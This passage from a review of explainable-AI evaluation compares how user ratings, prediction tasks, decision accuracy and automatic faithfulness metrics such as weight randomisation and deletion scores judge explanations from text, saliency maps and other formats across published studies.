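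The experiment also shows that presentation can change ratings. Heatmaps and bar charts displayed the same importance scores, but people who saw heatmaps found the system more predictable, even though they were no better at predicting it. When Schuff and colleagues added randomness to the classifier, accuracy fell but perceived predictability did not.

Hase and Bansal returned to ratings with two colleagues in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), this time for written explanations. The tasks were commonsense questions and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. A language model played the reader, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such readers can bypass the explanation. An explanation "leaks" if the reader can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. The gain for each example is 1 if the reader is right only with the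 explanation, −1 if the reader is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The final score is

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

This keeps the score from rising only because more of the explanations leak. The 902 ratings from crowd workers did not rise with the gains. Whether an explanation leaked was the best predictor of its rating, and leaking added 0.21 points on a five-point scale for the commonsense questions and 0.27 for the sentence pairs. People may therefore have given higher ratings to explanations that stated the answer clearly.

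Users' confidence can also rise without much gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after they read its self-explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

One study, *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), did find that ratings roughly agree with how accurately people predict the model. It tested a chat tool that offers several types of explanation. People judged word-level attributions helpful 83% of the time and predicted the model correctly in 91% of the cases where they used them. For counterfactuals, the figures were 25% and 85%. But only six people took part, four of whom wrote the paper, and there was no baseline without explanations. Participants also saw explanations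 of the same outputs they had to predict, so some explanations may have revealed the answer. Baer and colleagues found that self-reports tracked simulation accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

### Two film reviews

In one example from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Students had to predict whether the output would change when the sentence was edited to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which it did not. Among students given LIME or Prototype explanations, three of six answers were right before they saw the explanations and five of six afterwards.

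LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive. Prototype showed a review that also followed a complaint with "but" and mild praise, and it marked "but" and "funny" as important. The edited sentence still had both words.

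The explanations did not help users with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network also classified as positive. The output changed to negative for the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". After seeing the explanations, users got only seven of 13 answers right, and accuracy was no higher than in the first round for any method.

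Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive prediction likely. The rule may well be true, but a reader can't tell from it what happens when "bittersweet" is gone. LIME listed all three words the edit replaced, but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would conclude that replacing them hardly matters. Decision Boundary showed a different edit, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet", that would make the prediction negative, but it was hard to tell whether "teary" would have the same effect. Prototype showed a review praising a first-time director and marked no words as important.

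Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the features that the positive prediction depended on. The new words may also have mattered, and "devoid" could have turned the prediction negative on its own. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the original sentence can leave out a word that the sentence does not contain.

### Does simulatability stand in for faithfulness?

Researchers often treat simulation tests as tests of faithfulness. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) uses one partly to judge how well explanations reflect the model. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) states that leakage-adjusted scores rest on the assumption that explanations are faithful if they make a model easier to simulate.

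If an explanation that doesn't leak the answer helps people predict the model's outputs, that suggests they learned something true about the model. But if their predictions don't improve, they may only have been unable to use a faithful explanation.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested an explanation that was almost certainly faithful to the model. One of their models was a logistic regression that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake by adding up a weight for each word, and the explanation highlighted words according to those weights. People who saw the highlights during training correctly predicted the model's output 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who did not. The difference was not significant, so by the simulation test, showing people the model's own weights did not significantly improve their understanding of it.

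The explanations did not help in Arora and colleagues' study, even though a test item followed every two training items, so people had little to remember. Forgetting may therefore not fully explain such failures, although Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they learned from the examples. Predicting the output also means combining the weights of all the words in a review, which is hard to do in one's head even with a good memory.

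Arora and colleagues also asked people to edit reviews to make the model less confident, which requires knowing only a few influential words. With the highlights in view, people lowered its confidence by 21.3 points, against 8.0 without them, so the same faithful explanation helped with one task but not another. After the highlights were removed, the figures were 8.9 and 5.9, a borderline significant difference.

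Which explanation method best helps people predict a model's answers also depends on the model. González and colleagues compared two attribution methods, simple gradients and integrated gradients, which both score words by how sensitive the output is to them. The models answered questions by picking a phrase from a passage. For an accurate model, people predicted the answer 84% of the time with integrated gradients and 79% with simple gradients. For a model that always chose the first occurrence of the question's last word, they predicted it 58% of the time with integrated gradients and 69% with simple gradients.

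Both methods beat the baselines of 45% and 16%, unlike most of the methods in Hase and Bansal's experiment. However, González and colleagues kept the highlights visible during the test, and highlights near the chosen phrase can reveal the answer. They argue that withholding explanations makes the task too hard to learn from a few examples, so people fall back on their own beliefs about the right answer.

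In another task, people had to pick the better of two fairly good models. They chose correctly 85% of the time with simple gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance. In half of their comments on integrated gradients, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were more faithful, in which case an expert might have used them better.

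*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that heatmaps' faithfulness scores on deletion tests were poor predictors of how much the heatmaps helped people simulate a model.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, measured ratings, simulatability and faithfulness together. They adapted Hase and Bansal's forward test for 36 participants, who predicted whether a detector would label a text as written by a human or a machine. To measure faithfulness, the researchers mixed sentences from human and machine texts into one document and checked whether the word with the highest score came from the kind of text the detector had named.

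| Method | "I understand why" (1 to 5) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.60 | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.546 |
| SHAP | 3.06 | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.692 |
| Anchor | 2.57 | 69.4% | 69.9% | 0.589 |

Participants rated LIME highest on all three questions, including whether its explanations would help them in the next round, but it was the only method that significantly lowered their accuracy at predicting the model (p = 0.006). It also did no better than random scores on the faithfulness test, where random scores got 0.565. SHAP did best on that test, but its gain in participants' accuracy was not significant (p = 0.55). Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may explain part of LIME's result, because LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP scored every word in the text.

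## Preferred explanations and the decisions people make with them

Most people who use an AI system can see its output, so they need to decide whether to act on it rather than predict it. An explanation can help them accept good advice or reject bad advice. It can also make them accept more of both, which raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors as well as how much they trust it.

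### Judging the fat content of meals

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that the preference between two kinds of explanation reversed when the task changed from predicting an AI to making decisions with it. The AI judged from a photo whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. It came with one of two explanations:

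- **Examples.** Four photos showed other plates that the AI categorised as similar. This kind is called inductive, because readers have to draw their own conclusion from particular cases.
- **Ingredient lists.** The explanation named the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. This kind is rule-based, or deductive, because readers apply general facts about ingredients to the plate in front of them.

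The researchers simulated the AI and had it misidentify foods in the photos of six of the 24 plates. On one plate it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, so the ingredient list named foods that weren't there. On another it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could discover by comparing the plate with the four examples.

In the first experiment, people saw the plate's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real use of the system. In the second experiment, people judged each plate themselves. Of the 102 people whose answers counted, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. Those 65 saw both kinds of explanation, with 12 plates for each kind.

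| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with the AI (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error | 40% with examples, 41% with lists | 63% with examples, 48% with lists |

Buçinca and colleagues asked the people in the prediction task which AI they would prefer if they had to judge the fat content of plates, not which explanation they liked for predicting. Most chose the examples, while most of those who actually judged plates chose the lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

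In the decision task, 68% of people also said that the AI with ingredient lists was the more helpful one. Yet they caught its errors more often with examples. The overall accuracy hides this because the AI was usually right, and on those plates people did slightly better with lists (81% against 78%, not a significant difference). Weighting by the 18 right and six wrong recommendations gives

examples: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%

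lists: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

If the three-point advantage of lists is real, people would get equally many answers right with either kind of explanation when the AI is wrong one time in six. With a more accurate AI, they would get more answers right overall with lists, though they would still miss more of the AI's errors.

In one respect, people's ratings matched their performance. They found the AI more helpful with explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy from 68% to 74%. People with no AI scored 46%. But people would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation, so even with explanations they did no better than the AI alone.

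Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decisions had to study every explanation. They rated the lists as more demanding, so they preferred the examples. People judging plates could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. They may have found the lists too much work to check, and may also have taken them as a sign of a more competent AI.

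This is plausible, but the two experiments don't establish it because the tasks differed in more than effort. For example, only the people predicting the AI knew the true fat content.

A third study gives the idea some support. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking through each decision made participants pay more attention to the explanations. However, if 11 people chose at random, eight or more would pick the examples about one time in nine. The 11 participants were also mostly graduate students, while the online participants came from a crowdsourcing site.

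*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tests effort more directly. 199 people looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some designs showed a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others showed them only after people had made their own choice, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, people picked out the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate designs and 27% with the delayed ones. With no AI, they did so 49% of the time.

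Across these designs, people who reported more trust and a stronger preference did worse when the AI was wrong. Part of this may reflect differences between people, because someone who trusts an AI more will accept more of its mistakes. Average preference did not differ significantly between the immediate and delayed designs (3.78 and 3.62 out of 5). But people who enjoy demanding thinking preferred the immediate designs, although the delayed ones helped them more when the AI was wrong.

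Neither experiment provides evidence about faithfulness, because neither used a trained model that the explanations could be faithful to. An ingredient list counted as wrong if it did not match the food on the plate.

### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested a real model with 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both.

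The AI's advice was right on 70% of the X-rays. Three radiologists rated the correctness of its explanations from 1 to 7. When the advice was right, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it. When the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out signs that would be relevant to it. Kayser and colleagues averaged the three ratings and split the explanations at the median into more and less correct. This gives four situations, since either kind of explanation could come with right or wrong advice.

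| AI's advice | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Revealing: it can expose the error | Misleading: it makes the error look reasonable |
| Right | Confusing: it casts doubt on good advice | Convincing: it supports good advice |

An incorrect explanation is useful when the advice is wrong. If the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia and the heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of the image, a doctor has a reason to reject the suggestion.

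Participants preferred text explanations, which had an average rank of 1.85, where 1 is best, compared with 2.05 for text and a map together, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for a map alone. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. The researchers had told them that each condition used a different AI, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

Averaged over all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI's advice was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with maps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with both. When the advice was wrong but the text was more correct, people agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than with no explanation.

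Text also had an advantage over maps when the advice was right but the explanation was less correct, making people 6.6 points more accurate. Both results make sense if text makes people more willing to agree with the AI, whether its advice is good or bad. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

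Text and maps together worked best in the revealing and convincing situations, where the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice. There, people were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though some other effects did not. In the misleading and confusing situations, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

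A hospital can't show only the helpful explanations, because it doesn't know in advance when the AI is wrong. But before adopting a system, it could ask radiologists to check whether the explanations tend to be worse when the advice is worse.

After each X-ray, participants also rated how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right. Text again got the highest ratings, but within each format, ratings were higher when people had answered correctly. When people correctly rejected the AI's advice, they gave higher ratings to less correct saliency maps, which suggests that they knew a bad map had helped them. Like Hase and Bansal's regression, this analysis compares ratings with whether people answered correctly, not with how much the explanations improved their accuracy.

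Having to rate every explanation may also have made participants study the explanations more than they would at work. If Buçinca and colleagues are right about effort, the result that text and maps work well together may not hold for doctors who only glance at them.

Kayser and colleagues state that their measure of correctness is different from faithfulness. Suppose that a classifier predicts pneumonia because of a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, but the explanation mentions a cloudy patch that is really in the lung. Radiologists would rate the explanation as correct, although the patch did not affect the prediction. Something like this could happen in their system, because it generated explanations after the prediction, from the predicted label and the image, and had learned to write them from radiologists' reports. The experiment did not test for this.

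### Choosing a format for each user

If people differ in which explanations they like and which help them, a system could learn both and choose explanations for each person. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, built such a system for a driving simulator. At each junction, a navigation agent suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a saliency map over the view from the car, or a decision tree (a flowchart of true/false checks). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

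Thirty people completed three drives with each format, then ranked sentences highest, maps second and trees last. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with maps, but they made the fewest consecutive mistakes with trees. People took longer to read the trees, but Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong.

People did not perform best with the format they favoured. This is weak evidence, because dividing 30 people by their favourite format leaves small groups. Sentences may also have succeeded partly because there were only six possible ones. Some participants said it was easier to memorise the correct sentences than to learn to recognise a bad explanation. The researchers increased the number to 47 for their next study.

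The adaptive method keeps two records for each format: how often the user said they did not want to see it again, and how often they took a wrong turn with it. It turns each record into a score,

score = −(negatives × total ÷ positives) ÷ k

where k is the number of formats with at least one negative. For the preference record, a negative is a "no" from the user, and for the performance record it is a wrong turn. A standard function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities of showing each format. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results.

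This gives one set of probabilities based on preference and another based on performance. The method mixes them:

balanced = λ × preference + (1 − λ) × performance

A neural network predicts which way the user will turn. If it predicts the best turn, λ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it predicts a mistake, λ is 1 minus the probability of the mistake. The user therefore gets more of what they like when the network confidently predicts the best turn, and more of what has worked when it confidently predicts a mistake.

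For example, suppose a user has seen each format ten times, likes sentences, and does best with trees.

| Format | "No" answers | Wrong turns | Preference | Performance | Balanced, λ = 0.8 | Balanced, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 4 | 59% | 13% | 50% | 22% |
| Saliency map | 2 | 5 | 37% | 4% | 31% | 11% |
| Decision tree | 5 | 1 | 3% | 83% | 19% | 67% |

The user will probably get a sentence at an easy junction and a tree at a hard one.

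In a second study, 60 people each drove with the balanced method and one alternative. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions (p = 0.02) and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04) with the balanced method than with a version that followed only their preferences. They gave the preference-only version more positive feedback during the drives, but afterwards they did not rate it as better at accommodating their preferences. Those ratings were higher for the balanced method, though not significantly (p = 0.12). People also preferred the balanced method to randomly chosen formats and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with it.

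The balanced method did not differ significantly from always showing sentences or from a version based only on performance. Silva and colleagues conclude that it is no worse than the best single format, but only 12 people made the comparison with sentences, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Since the performance-only version did about as well, it is also unclear whether using preferences helped. The method also needs information about the best turn to count mistakes. A navigation system might have that information, but a system that advises on medical diagnoses usually would not have the equivalent.

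The experiment made bad explanations easy to recognise. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and gave an irrelevant reason, such as the weather or the radio, for every wrong suggestion. They told participants to do the opposite of what was suggested when they saw such a reason, so in effect people had to spot it in a sentence, a picture or a flowchart. An unfaithful explanation of a real model may not contain an irrelevant reason. For example, a model that relied on the weather could still produce a sentence about the shortest route.

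### How closely ratings follow performance

Ratings and decisions can still be related. In an earlier experiment, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people to answer commonsense questions with advice from a virtual agent. Each person saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none, and then rated how understandable and usable the explanations were on a 30-item questionnaire. People who gave higher ratings answered more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15. For a sample of that size, the 95% interval is about 0.03 to 0.26, which overlaps with the range that Schuff and colleagues found for perceived predictability and accuracy.

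A designer also can't use a correlation across people to decide which kind of explanation to use. Ratings differed between the kinds, with counterfactuals averaging 177 points and probability scores 145, but accuracy did not differ significantly. An evaluator who chose the highest-rated kind would have had no evidence that it led to better answers.

People can prefer a less useful explanation even when all the options are faithful to the model. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) took a single decision tree that controlled a simulated car and presented it as a tree, as a program, or as text in one of two layouts. All the formats came from the rules that the car actually followed. The 231 participants rated text as more usable than the tree, but they predicted the car's actions better with the tree. A preference for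 a less useful explanation is therefore not by itself a sign that people have chosen an unfaithful one.

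## Heatmaps on images ranked by users, by tasks and by automatic metrics

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some heatmap methods produce almost the same outline of the object in a photo when the model's weights are random. A heatmap on a photo is easy to judge by eye, and one that outlines the bird looks right when the model answers "bird", even if the method would produce almost the same outline with random weights.

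### Randomising the weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An explanation of what the network learned should therefore change when the weights do. The weight randomisation test checks this in four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
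3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by checking whether both put the pixels in the same order of importance.

The toy wolf classifier computes 3·snow + 1·snout. Its gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes, and is 3 for snow and 1 for the snout. If random weights turn the formula into −2·snow + 5·snout, the gradient becomes −2 and 5, so a map of the gradient changes and passes the test. A method that always outlines the animal would give the same map for both formulas and fail, even if the map looked sensible.

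Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on several methods and networks, including one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same at every stage. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which leaves a clean drawing of the object.

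After several rounds of randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so features of the photo remain visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

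An edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in an image, produces images much like those from guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues attribute part of the resemblance to how image networks are built. In a simple network with one layer of filters, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout an even patch of sky, so the gradient is uniform there. Different units are active at edges, so edges stand out even when the weights are random.

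The test separates visual appeal from faithfulness because it changes the model and keeps the photo the same. If a map looks equally convincing for a trained network and a random one, its appeal comes from the photo. Passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass.

Failing the check is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task and data. When a photo contains only one object, a map may highlight it for any network because there is little else to highlight. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The results also depend on the similarity measure. On a measure that compares local patterns in two images, Grad-CAM's maps in the 2018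 experiment stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed substantially when the weights were random.

### Finding faulty dog classifiers

Even a heatmap that reflects the model may not help people notice that something is wrong with the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photos of dogs, the model's predicted breeds, and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

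One model was sound. Each of the others had a fault: wrong labels in the training data, random weights in the top layer, test photos of breeds the model had not learned, or reliance on the background. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the photo.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
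| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because of the predicted breeds. Someone who sees a poodle labeled as a beagle can reject the model without a heatmap. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) confirms that the predicted labels can be enough. In its simulation of the wrong-labels case, a neural network standing in for the tester was over 95% accurate when it was given only the photo and the prediction.

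The model that relied on the background was harder to detect. Most testers said its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the photo they expected, yet some still recommended it. The heatmaps probably did show the problem. In a related experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, and all 15 methods they tried gave weight to the background. People can therefore see evidence of a fault in a heatmap and still not act on it.

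Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the labels when the subject is less familiar to them than dogs. Their study also had no group without heatmaps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a similar study of 200 people that included such a group. Only some of the participants were warned that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. The paper concludes that explanations may not reveal such a signal to people who don't already know about it.

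### Three heatmap methods on three kinds of measure

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on self-reports, tasks and automatic metrics. The 168 participants in the final sample, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from only one method. The maps explained a standard network trained on ImageNet.

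In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photos from one category with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of photos in that category the network classified correctly, and predicted which of six more photos it would get right. After the last round, they rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the maps and the network.

The automatic metrics covered four properties:

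- **Faithfulness.** Deletion blackens the most important pixels first. Insertion restores them to a blurred copy of the photo. Monotonicity checks whether confidence rises in step with the importance of the pixels restored.
- **Conciseness.** Sparseness and entropy both measure whether a map concentrates on a few pixels.
- **Stability.** Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the photo changes slightly.
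- **Localisation.** This is the share of the map's total importance that falls inside a box that people drew around the object.

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network (1 to 5) | higher | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
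| Wrong predictions about photos | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | lower | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Localisation | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. The 95% intervals suggest that any difference from Grad-CAM in satisfaction is smaller than about a third of a point. People might still prefer one method if they saw the maps side by side. Students who compared maps this way in the ShapBPT experiment ranked Grad-CAM first three times as often as LIME.

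In the tasks, Grad-CAM's users estimated the network's accuracy better than the other two groups and made fewer wrong predictions than LIME's users. They also made fewer wrong predictions than guided backpropagation's users, but that difference was not significant. The differences were small, and all three groups had error rates only a little below the 50% expected from random guessing. After two practice rounds, 96% of participants had agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps.

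Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics. It was best on two of the three faithfulness metrics but last on the third, insertion. The score for conciseness is also doubtful. Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness as a sign of a concise map, but on that reading sparseness and entropy rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. If high sparseness indicates a concise map instead, the two metrics give the same ranking and guided backpropagation is best on five of the seven.

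Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for categories whose maps had better scores. With seven metrics and three methods, there were 21 tests. Five gave a significant result in the expected direction, and seven gave a significant result in the opposite direction. (Reading sparseness the other way round would make it seven and five.)

Nine of the tests involved the faithfulness metrics. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. Better monotonicity scores were associated with worse estimates for guided backpropagation, and better insertion scores with worse estimates for LIME. The other five results were not significant, including all three for Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most.

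These tests probably overstate the significance of the results. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each category, but the analysis counted every participant's estimate for a category as further evidence. It accounted for differences between people but not between categories. If people guess about 75% for every category, for example, they will be far off for one where the network is right 40% of the time, whatever the heatmap looks like. Any metric that happens to be high for that category will then seem to make their estimates worse.

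Kares and colleagues suggest Grad-CAM when users' understanding matters most and guided backpropagation when faithfulness does, as in a regulatory audit, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Guided backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test, but it can still score well on deletion. A good deletion score means that the network's confidence depends on the highlighted pixels, and most image classifiers may well depend on the outlines of objects. An auditor also needs the map to look different if the network has learned something it shouldn't have, and deletion doesn't test that.

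### Whether automatic scores predict what helps people

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* describes a larger experiment, with 1,150 participants and three scenarios. In the first, a network used the background to tell wolves from huskies. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

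Participants had three training sessions, each with five photos and the network's answers. Most groups also saw heatmaps, and each person saw only one kind. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photo without using the network. After each session, participants predicted the network's answers for seven new photos without heatmaps, but they could look back at the training examples.

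The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps and combined the three sessions into a utility score. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the photo) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
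| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant gains for wolves and huskies. For leaves, the significant gains came from SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. No method helped with the foxes.

Deletion scores were weakly, and possibly negatively, related to utility, and some of the least useful methods for wolves and leaves were among the best on deletion. Low faithfulness also couldn't explain the failure with foxes, where the scores were no worse than elsewhere. Six methods per scenario are too few to show whether the relation is negative.

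Two other properties looked more promising. Simpler maps, measured by how well their image files compress, were more useful for wolves and huskies, but the pattern was not clear for leaves. Across all three scenarios, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. A heatmap can show that the network uses a fox's ears, but not whether it uses their shape, size or colour. If the two kinds of fox have similar ears, even a perfectly faithful heatmap won't show people which difference the network relies on.

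In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested decisions instead of predictions by showing 320 people photos with a network's label and confidence, and asking whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. Others saw the three most similar training photos with that label, or a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the network.

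| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, although one of them, the prominent-object map, had no connection to the network. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar photos than with confidence alone. But two thirds of the labels were wrong, many because the researchers had altered the photos to fool the network. This high share of wrong labels gave an advantage to people who rejected labels more often, as users of the prominent-object map did. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photos and weighted the rest by how common they are,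 heatmaps raised accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%.

They then compared people's accuracy on each photo with three automatic scores for its heatmap. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

All three scores measure overlap with a box that a person drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, though researchers often cite this result as evidence about faithfulness. The comparison also used only photos that the network had classified correctly, so it can't show whether better heatmaps help people catch the network's errors.

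The correlations may also be too low, because only about two people judged each photo with each kind of heatmap. Random error in a measurement weakens its correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of accuracy)

If the overlap scores have no random error (a reliability of 1) and the accuracy figures have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.22. The true correlation for Grad-CAM on ImageNet could therefore be moderate, though the results near zero would stay near zero after correcting for this error.

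### Differences other than faithfulness

When people do better with one heatmap method than another, faithfulness is only one possible reason. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for describing these methods, lists how many unnecessary pixels a method highlights, whether it adds misleading visual patterns, and how it responds to changes in the model. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in all three comparisons differed in appearance and complexity, but often only slightly in faithfulness scores.

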